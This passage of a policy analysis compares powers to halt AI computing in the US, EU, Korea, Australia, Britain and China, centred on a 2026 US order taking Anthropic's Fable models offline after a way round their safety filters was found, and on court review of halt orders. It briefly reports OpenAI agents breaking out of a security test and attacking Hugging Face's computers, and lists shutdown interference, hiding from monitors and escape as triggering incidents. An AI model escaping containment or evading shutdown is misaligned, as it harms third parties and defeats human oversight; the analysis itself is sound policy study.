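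## Powers to halt compute in democracies and their use

Democratic governments also have laws that could stop some AI computing, and in June 2026 the United States used one to take two of the world's most capable models offline within a day. Legislators wrote most of these laws to control exports, fight wars or respond to cyberattacks, much as Chinese legislators wrote the Emergency Response Law with floods and epidemics in mind. The main powers now in force differ in what triggers them, who decides to use them, and what they cover.

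| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it reaches | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Risk that an export will serve, for example, foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | Exports by the company that receives it | Chip sales to China; Anthropic's models, 2026 |
| US emergency economic powers | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | President | Transactions and property with a foreign interest | Sanctions; ban on Kaspersky software, 2024 |
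| US Communications Act, s. 706 | Proclaimed war or threat of war, for wired networks | President | Communication facilities | Radio stations, 1941 |
| US Defense Production Act | Needs of national defense | President | Contracts, materials, facilities | Reports on large AI models, 2023–25 |
| EU AI Act, Art. 93 | Breach of duties or a systemic risk | European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | None public |
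| Korea's informatization act, Art. 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central agency | Developers, providers and users of AI services | None public |
| Australia's critical infrastructure act | Serious incident that existing regulators cannot handle | Home affairs minister | Critical assets, including some data centers | None public |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage to welfare or security | Ministers, then Parliament | Almost any activity | None |

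### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic, an American AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable was the same model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Perez explains that the public version had filters that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a way round those filters, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the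 company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

A written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., while the models were still available. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, wherever they were, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the telephone call and less than five hours after the written order.

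The order restricted access to two Anthropic models but not the company's use of its chips. Its other models kept working, and it could still train new ones. The order did bar foreign employees, including some who might have done that work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that this could exclude the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reason. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute set out a fair process based on technical facts. Katie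 Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it.

Officials believed Anthropic would not take a warning seriously. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could help produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government released no technical finding, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the technique was.

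### A contested legal basis

The government did not publish its order or explain the legal basis. Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, without public consultation, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law against people who merely use a model unprecedented.

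The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it covered foreigners from every country. It is also unsettled whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. The user never receives the weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter appeared, thought such a basis at least plausible, because the rules define controlled technology broadly enough to cover some of what a model writes.

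In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

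On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Both models were available again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique and had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

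The order took both models away from Americans too, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens. A company that checked identity documents could have kept serving them, so a similar order might block much less use. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. That claim seems too strong for Fable, which ran only on servers Anthropic controlled or rented, but it would apply to any model whose weights are already public.

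The episode also put pressure on other companies. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime in practice, and an administration official said any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

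### American powers over machines

The United States has no general licence for cloud or data-center companies, so officials have no equivalent of China's B11 licence to revoke. Export law is a poor substitute inside the country because, as Tan notes, sales of computing to a company operating in the United States are not exports under the department's authority, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers therefore gave U.S. officials more influence over a data center in Johor than export law gives them over one in Virginia.

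The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use it to order a company to stop serving a foreign customer, but a training run by an American company on its own chips has no obvious foreign party. The act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", which lawyers could argue include a model's answers.

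Officials have used the act against software, though slowly. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from the American market under an emergency order on foreign technology. It let the company keep sending updates to existing customers until the end of September, because cutting them off at once would have left their computers unprotected.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is more drastic. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States, the president can close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control, with compensation for the owner. Franklin Roosevelt used the section to control radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A data center that serves the public over fibre might count as a facility for wire communication, but a private cluster that only trains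 models fits that definition less easily. Like China's power to restrict networks, section 706 would not by itself stop a training run inside one building.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies more directly to the machines. It lets the president make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense. An official could use it to claim chips for the military, but the chips would keep running, as they would under requisition in China. Arguing that leaving chips idle promotes national defense would be a bolder use of the act, and no president appears to have tried it.

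The act has already helped the US government find large AI projects. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering powers to require reports from companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and from owners of clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s, about 500 times the size at which companies had to join Shanghai's 2025 register. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement.

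In the United States, utilities, regional grid operators and state regulators usually manage electricity, rather than the federal government. In a shortage, grid operators can order utilities to cut off customers to stop the whole network from failing. In February 2021 the Texas operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts during a winter storm, and millions of homes lost power. Halting any AI cluster would take a far smaller cut, but the operator was balancing supply and demand, not responding to what customers did with the power. In an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate or deliver electricity. The Energy Department used it in May 2025 to keep a Michigan coal plant open. The section does not clearly allow the secretary to order a customer's power cut off.

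### The AI Kill Switch Act

Recent American AI policy has avoided creating a power to halt AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed a week before the Anthropic order, states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, recommends audits and internal controls and contains nothing about halting a model, according to Perez.

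The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would fill part of the gap. It would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill had not become law by early October, when Perez completed his survey.

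The bill covers four kinds of incident: a model interferes with its own shutdown, hides what it is doing from monitors, escapes control, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that its developer did not intend. The company would have to save the model's weights and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and inspectors would then check. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime, and a request left unanswered for five days would count as refused. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, far more than the 30,000-yuan maximum for breaching a Chinese licence condition.

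It covers less than its title suggests, applying only to companies that offer an AI system to outsiders, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and developed it with more than $100 million worth of computing. A laboratory could avoid it by keeping its most dangerous model internal, just as developers in China can avoid the generative AI measures. The secretary could act only after an incident, and would send orders to developers rather than to the landlords and cloud providers that control the buildings.

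The bill also excludes conduct during structured testing. In July 2026, days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers such a case, but officials could reply that the bill requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

### The European Union and South Korea

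Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Refusing can bring a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The power applies to the European market, so a company could withdraw its model there and still run it on the same servers for customers elsewhere, or keep training a successor.

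The act also requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to have a stop button or a similar procedure. According to Perez, the duty falls on private parties. The provider builds the button, the user's staff decide when to press it, and no public authority may press it for them.

Europe's best-known halt of an AI service relied on privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the regulator. The service kept running for users elsewhere. A national regulator without authority over a company's servers can therefore make the company act quickly, but only to withdraw from one market.

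South Korea has something closer to a halt order. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the minister for science can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company ordered to use it might not have it. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the government and no office is responsible for it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order an operator to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

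### Last resorts in Australia and Britain

Australia's government can operate computers it does not own during a serious cyber incident. Under 2021 amendments to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the home affairs minister can authorize directions to the owner of a critical asset. An owner that is unwilling or unable to respond can be ordered to do something or to stop doing it. If an order would not work, and the prime minister and defence minister agree, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, can change how the computers function or disconnect them.

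The government can use these powers only if an incident threatens the country's stability, defence or security and existing regulators have no practical way of dealing with it. An authorization lasts at most 20 days. The act covers data centers mainly when they store or process data for governments or other critical infrastructure, so a bank's cloud provider could qualify, but an AI company's private training cluster probably would not. The powers are better suited to responding to an attack on a data center than to stopping a dangerous model running inside one.

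Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, told the House of Commons in June 2026 that Britain had no power to shut down a dangerous data center, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He was right about standing powers, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations with the force of a statute, and these may ban specified activities. The regulations lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use the act even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they might hesitate to use it for an AI model.

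Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let regulations empower a minister to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, in an AI emergency, according to the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, backed the proposal. Computer Weekly describes it as aimed at AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

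The government resisted, and Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that it said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". On 19 October it tabled its own amendment on learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets a clause tabled that month as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections would help officials decide whether to order a halt, but would not give them the power to order one.

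The bill contains no kill switch, but it would give Britain a better view of private clusters than MIIT gets from China's licensing system. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee commercial data centers of at least 1 megawatt and centers of at least 10 megawatts that serve only their owner. Ten megawatts would run about 8,000 H100-class chips, so the largest training sites would be regulated even if they serve only their owners. Ministers could also give directions to the regulators under a clause that a committee debated in February, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026).

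### Counting the laws that can stop AI

The most systematic comparison is Perez's survey of forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, an executive order, international texts, technical standards and company policies. He asked whether each one lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires the system to be built so that someone can stop it. He also recorded whether the halt would apply to the running system, a service, its sale, or its development. He left out laws on older activities in which people now use AI, such as driving.

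Seven laws and regulations contain at least one kind of binding requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures on AI services, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws target the system in operation. California's provision is the weakest. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-made content.

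The figure of seven out of forty understates the powers that exist in law. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing the same problem. Others, such as company safety policies, are voluntary. Without the chatbot laws, company commitments, standards, international texts and two White House documents, thirteen laws and regulations remain, and the seven are more than half of them. The survey also excludes general statutes such as export control law, and the American government used one of these statutes in June.

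Perez's second study suggests that, for advanced AI, a lack of legal authority to halt a system may be a smaller problem than a lack of technical means. He had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. In 632 of them, a stop was possible in principle but nobody stopped the system because something was missing, usually a legal power (506 cases). Among the 35 cases in which the system acted with little supervision, 30 lacked a technical element. Half of those 30 involved vehicles, and he warns that the classification of autonomy was the least reliable part of the data, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. Still, it is a reason not to expect a new statute alone to produce a working halt.

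### Speed or scope

The Anthropic case is evidence that democracies can act nearly as fast as Beijing, at least when the target is one company. Beijing is commonly thought to be faster because it can act without debating a bill or waiting for a judge. Users lost Fable about a day after Amazon's first call, while China's regulators restricted Didi two days after its listing and stopped Ant's listing ten days after its founder's speech. The targets were not alike, and one American case cannot show how often Washington would act so fast. But the delay in that case came from Anthropic's refusal to act on a telephone call, not from any legal procedure.

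The two systems could still differ in how quickly they can halt compute when a company fights back. An American company can ask a federal court for an injunction, and Anthropic might have done so if the controls had lasted. Most of the other powers that democracies hold have never been used against AI, so nobody knows how quickly a Korean minister or the European Commission would act.

The two governments' powers differ much more clearly in scope. The American order named one company and two models, and did not shut down any chips. To stop all large training runs in the United States, the president would have to read the Defense Production Act more broadly than usual, identify a foreign threat that justifies restricting purely domestic computing, or persuade each company to stop. In China, one general emergency statute covers machines regardless of who owns them, and the same government controls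 the grid and the telecom carriers.

Chinese officials can also use licence renewals, registers, inspections and appointments to prepare for a halt years in advance. The United States dropped its main reporting requirement for large clusters in 2025 and now relies mostly on agreements and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House. That influence may be strong, as OpenAI's delay suggests, but a new president or a determined company could end it, and it does not give officials a list of data centers.

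American officials have two practical advantages that narrow the gap. Their control over Nvidia's chips extends to facility (d), the rented cluster in Johor. The most capable American models are also trained by just a few companies, so officials could reach every one of those companies with a handful of letters, if the companies chose to obey.

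## Court and appeal records on halt orders

Chinese, American and European law all let companies challenge a halt order in court, and in all three systems the order normally stays in force during the case. The main difference is how readily judges will suspend an order before ruling on the case.

Suppose officials order an AI company in Hangzhou to stop a training run on its own cluster because they believe the model could help hackers. The company thinks the officials have misread a test result.

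### Notice and hearing in China

A company's rights depend on the kind of order it receives. The Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, gives the most protection. Before imposing a penalty, officials must tell the company the facts and the legal basis, and listen to its reply. For heavy penalties, such as revoking a licence or suspending a business, the company has five working days to request a hearing. Officials must announce the hearing date at least seven working days ahead, and someone who did not investigate the case must preside. Officials may not increase the penalty because the company defended itself.

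A company that used all the time it was allowed could delay the penalty by at least two and a half weeks. With a cluster of 10,000 H100s, it would need about two months to train a model as large as China's biggest so far, so it could finish more than a quarter of the run during the delay.

Officials in a hurry would instead order the company to stop using equipment under the Emergency Response Law. Such an order is not a penalty, so the company has no right to a hearing first. The Administrative Compulsion Law gives the company little help because it sets the procedure for sealing premises and seizing equipment but leaves emergency measures to other statutes. Its Article 43 bars officials from cutting off a home's electricity to enforce a decision, but the ban doesn't cover businesses.

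The quickest way to halt a run is an informal request. Under a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, courts do not hear complaints about "administrative guidance", the category that covered part of the regulator's instructions to Alibaba in 2021. A company that stops a run after a phone call from MIIT therefore has nothing to appeal.

### A year of appeals

If the Hangzhou company gets a formal order, it has 60 days to ask for administrative reconsideration, a review inside the government. MIIT would normally review a complaint about a provincial communications administration, and it also reviews complaints about its own decisions. The reviewers have 60 days to decide and can take 30 more. If the company loses at MIIT, it can sue or ask the State Council for a ruling, which is final.

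The company could also go straight to court under *The Administrative Litigation Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017). Under Article 15, an intermediate court, the second of China's four court levels, hears suits against ministries. It has six months to decide, and a higher court has three months to decide an appeal. Including the time allowed for filing, the two stages take about ten months, or thirteen if the company asks for reconsideration first. Higher courts can extend these limits.

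On paper, a company challenging a halt order is in a good position. The agency must prove that its order was lawful, and the court treats any evidence the agency doesn't produce on time as nonexistent (Article 34). Judges can cancel an order for weak evidence, faulty procedure, abuse of power or "evident inappropriateness".

A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a halt order, so the company's cluster would stay off during the case. Under Article 56, the company can ask the court to suspend the order if it would cause irreparable losses, but the court must also find that suspension would not damage the national or public interest. A judge would have difficulty finding that about a model that a ministry calls dangerous. Even a company that wins may not get its chips back, because Article 74 tells the court to declare an unlawful order illegal but leave it in place if cancelling it would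 seriously damage the national or public interest.

The company could then seek compensation. For an unlawful suspension of business, the State Compensation Law covers necessary running costs, such as wages and rent, but not lost profits. If AI chips rent for $2 an hour each, a halted cluster of 10,000 loses about $480,000 a day in potential income. Over ten months of litigation, the lost income would total roughly $140 million, and the company could recover only part of that.

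This is unlikely to change soon. The national legislature's 2026 plan lists a revision of the State Compensation Law only as a preparatory project, along with a telecom law and AI legislation. It doesn't mention the Administrative Litigation Law.

### Orders that no Chinese court will review

Article 13 of the litigation law bars courts from reviewing acts of state in areas such as defense and foreign affairs, rules that bind everyone, personnel decisions within agencies, and decisions that a statute makes final. The 2018 interpretation counts the declaration of a state of emergency as an act of state. A company could not directly challenge a nationwide ban on large training runs written as a general rule, but it could contest a specific order that enforced the ban.

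Some of the decisions most relevant to AI are final by statute, including those made in security reviews of data processing and of foreign investment. China used a foreign investment security review to undo Meta's purchase of Manus.

Courts cannot review Party decisions, because the litigation law covers only administrative agencies and organizations that legislation empowers to act like them. If a Party committee told China Telecom to close its AI halls, the order at facility (a) would be an internal instruction. A tenant could perhaps sue the carrier for breach of contract, but could not ask a judge to review the instruction. CAC's position is less clear, since it also operates under a second name as an office of the Party's Central Committee. It fined Didi under ordinary statutes, so a court could have reviewed the fine. If it issued a halt order under its Party name, a court would probably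 refuse to hear a challenge.

Judges also answer to the Party. In its March 2026 work report to the legislature, the Supreme People's Court listed the Party's "absolute leadership" among its guiding principles. Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, explains that the report's section titles show how the courts "implement the spirit" of Party policies. A judge who suspended a halt ordered by the top leadership would be acting against the principle of absolute Party leadership.

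### How often plaintiffs win in China

Suing the government is common in China. When the legislature passed the litigation law in 1989, *Like Throwing an Egg Against a Stone?* (Finder, 1989) described the prospect of officials defending their actions in court as a sharp departure from tradition. Courts concluded 2.83 million first-instance administrative cases between May 2015 and June 2025, according to *Top court strengthens govt dept regulatory oversight* (Cao, 2025). They accepted more than 330,000 in 2025, up 13.9% from the previous year, according to *Administrative case appeal rate and application for retrial rate decrease year-on-year* (GMT8 Press, 2026). There were also over 1.11 million reconsideration cases that year. The justice ministry says that 90% of them were "resolved substantially", according to *China makes headway in administration of justice in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026),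 which can include cases where the applicant settled or gave up.

The government publishes less about who wins. The Supreme People's Court reported that agencies' loss rate in cases that had gone through reconsideration fell by 0.7 percentage points in 2025, but did not give the rate itself. Chinese legal scholars have generally estimated that plaintiffs won fewer than one in ten cases before the 2014 revision of the litigation law, and somewhat more since. These figures are hard to interpret because many plaintiffs withdraw after the agency offers a compromise, and others bring hopeless complaints. Most cases concern matters such as land, policing and pensions, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen to an AI company.

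The examples the court publicised involve local officials. In one, judges cancelled a local government's decision to give a company the exclusive right to run shared electric bikes. The court also says judges corrected 367 problems in how officials treated businesses, including excessive penalties. So a city that shut a private cluster without backing from Beijing might well lose in court. The central government benefits from such rulings because they help it discipline local officials.

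Large companies rarely sue ministries, and Alibaba waived its right to defend itself before regulators fined it for antitrust violations. Angela Huyue Zhang has argued in earlier work on competition law that companies avoid challenging regulators because regulators have wide discretion and many ways to retaliate. An AI developer needs the same officials to approve its next model, its next building and its electricity supply. A lawsuit could gain it little compared with those approvals, particularly when the order will stay in force for most of a year anyway.

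Smaller firms sometimes risk suing regulators. Hainan Yutai, a fish-feed maker, sued the provincial price bureau over an antitrust fine of only 200,000 yuan. It won at trial in 2017 but lost on appeal, and the Supreme People's Court declined to reopen the case.

### American injunctions within days

American companies and users have stopped national security orders much faster. In August 2020 President Trump signed an order against WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On Friday 18 September the Commerce Department listed what it would ban from late Sunday, including app-store downloads and internet hosting and content delivery for the app in the United States, so it was partly an order to data centers to stop serving one customer.

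WeChat users, rather than its owner, Tencent, had already sued. Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco suspended the restrictions nationwide that weekend, before they took effect. She found that the users had raised serious questions about free speech, since many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. She thought the government had considerable evidence about the general threat from China but little evidence that banning WeChat for all American users would address it. An appeals court refused in October to lift the injunction, and President Biden withdrew the order the following June.

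A Pennsylvania judge blocked similar limits on hosting for TikTok in October 2020, two weeks before they were due to start. In March 2021, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction after the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. So American judges have ruled against the executive branch on national security even when the company was Chinese.

A similar lawsuit today might protect fewer people. In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally may block a policy only for the people who sue, not for everyone. This limit would matter more if users challenged a halt than if the developer did, because an injunction for the developer alone would still let it restart all its machines.

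### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The 2026 litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon was slower and had a mixed result. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from defense systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

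This was a purchasing ban rather than a halt, so Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. But the case is a recent test of how American judges treat a security order against an AI developer.

The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California cancelled one designation on 27 August. The statute behind it requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly.

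On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse some tasks fits that description regardless of motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and said the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision.

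The second ruling kept the restrictions in place. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defense contractors to keep treating the order as binding despite the California decision. The timing also favored the government, because the removal period had ended by about the start of September, before the appeals court ruled.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects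 a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Limits on American review

Judges usually accept the government's account of a foreign or military threat unless the evidence is plainly thin, but they still insist on some procedure. In 2014 the same Washington appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farms near a naval site. The judges held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but they did not question the president's judgment about security.

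Export controls are harder to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the general statute under which companies challenge agencies for acting arbitrarily or without evidence. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. If Anthropic had sued over the June 2026 directive, its best arguments would probably have been about speech and whether answering a user counts as an export, and a judge might never have ruled on whether the model was dangerous. The Malaysian landlord of facility (d) would face the same obstacle if it challenged an American licensing decision. Chinese companies face a comparable problem under China's Export Control Law, which makes the government's own review of a refused licence final.

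Congress can also remove much of a company's case by passing a statute. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app or face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court heard a challenge to the law on 10 January and unanimously upheld it a week later. The Court accepted that Congress had good reason to worry about China collecting data on 170 million Americans, and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

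The TikTok case shows that American law can require hosting companies to cut off a service that millions of people use. Congress debated for years before agreeing on the law, which gave ByteDance 270 days to sell. The courts upheld it, but TikTok was offline in the United States for less than a day before the incoming president promised not to enforce the ban. He then postponed enforcement repeatedly. A halt can therefore fail even after the courts uphold it, if the executive branch decides not to enforce it.

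Compensation is uncertain too. The US constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, but ordering a business to close often doesn't count as a taking. In 1942 the government shut most gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the owners were owed nothing, because officials had never taken possession of the mines. By the same reasoning, a company might be compensated if the army took over its AI chips but not if officials ordered it to leave them idle.

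### Review in the European Union

European law has explicit rules for each step. Before restricting a general-purpose AI model, the Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act first but must hear the provider afterwards. The provider has two months to challenge the decision at the EU's General Court.

The challenge does not suspend the decision. The court's president can suspend it if the provider has a plausible case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has interests that outweigh the public's. Financial loss alone usually doesn't count unless it threatens the company's survival. In February 2024, the president applied this test and rejected ByteDance's request to suspend a decision that put TikTok under the EU's rules for the largest platforms. ByteDance lost the main case that July. Companies can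 claim damages for an unlawful decision only if the breach of law is sufficiently serious.

| Step | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Required before a penalty, not before an emergency order | Depends on the statute | Ten working days, unless urgent |
| Hearing | On request, for heavy penalties | Depends on the statute | Usually in writing |
| Effect of a lawsuit | Order stays in force | Order stays in force | Order stays in force |
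| Early suspension | Possible, but a safety halt would rarely qualify | Sometimes within days | Possible, with a strict test |
| Time to judgment | Six months, plus three for an appeal | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Compensation for an unlawful halt | Running costs | Uncertain unless officials take over the property | Only for a serious breach |

### What the checks cost and prevent

Perez uses an escalator's stop button to explain two ways a halt can go wrong. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. But pressing the button without reason can also injure people, because the steps stop abruptly.

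Courts make unjustified halt orders less likely, but they also make it more likely that something dangerous will be allowed to continue. If WeChat had been a serious danger, Judge Beeler's injunction would have left Americans exposed to it for at least nine months. An AI company that expected a similar injunction could refuse an informal request to stop and keep training until a judge ruled. American officials may therefore hesitate to issue orders they would struggle to defend in court, including some that are justified.

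The checks need not slow a halt on its first day, as the order against Anthropic's Fable model showed. Judges matter more in the following weeks.

In China, a judge is unlikely to interrupt a halt, so officials can keep one in place for as long as the leadership wants. This also means that mistakes last longer. The Hangzhou company may be right about the test result, but the officials who would reconsider the order might work for the ministry that issued it. Officials can correct themselves without a judge. The American government lifted its restrictions on Fable in less than three weeks, after negotiating with the company. But that depends on whether someone inside the government is willing to hear that the order was wrong.

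Lawsuits also bring out information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that in the Pentagon case the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. That claim might have stood without a hearing.

Weak legal protection also discourages people from reporting problems. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of COVID-19 and central investigators had criticised it. An engineer at a company that Beijing favors might expect similar treatment for reporting that a model behaved dangerously. Officials may therefore be slow to learn of a danger, even if they can halt AI computing quickly.

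### Disputes that leave no record

Court records include only disputes that someone filed. Article 49 of China's litigation law requires a specific defendant, so a company cannot sue over the 2025 instruction to remove foreign chips from state-funded data centers unless it can identify the agency that issued the instruction. Reuters' sources did not know which agency issued it.

Many filed cases are also hard to find. Chinese courts concluded 36.2 million cases in 2025 and put 10.98 million judgments online. The two numbers are not directly comparable because almost 30% of the cases were proceedings to enforce earlier decisions, but a large share of rulings clearly stays offline. The litigation law also lets courts close trials that involve state secrets and withhold the parts of judgments that contain them. A dispute over a dangerous AI model would very likely involve state secrets.

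American records are fuller but have similar gaps. According to Perez, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest in June 2026 because the government had asked it to. Since the delay was formally voluntary, OpenAI had no order to challenge, and there is no court record of the disagreement.
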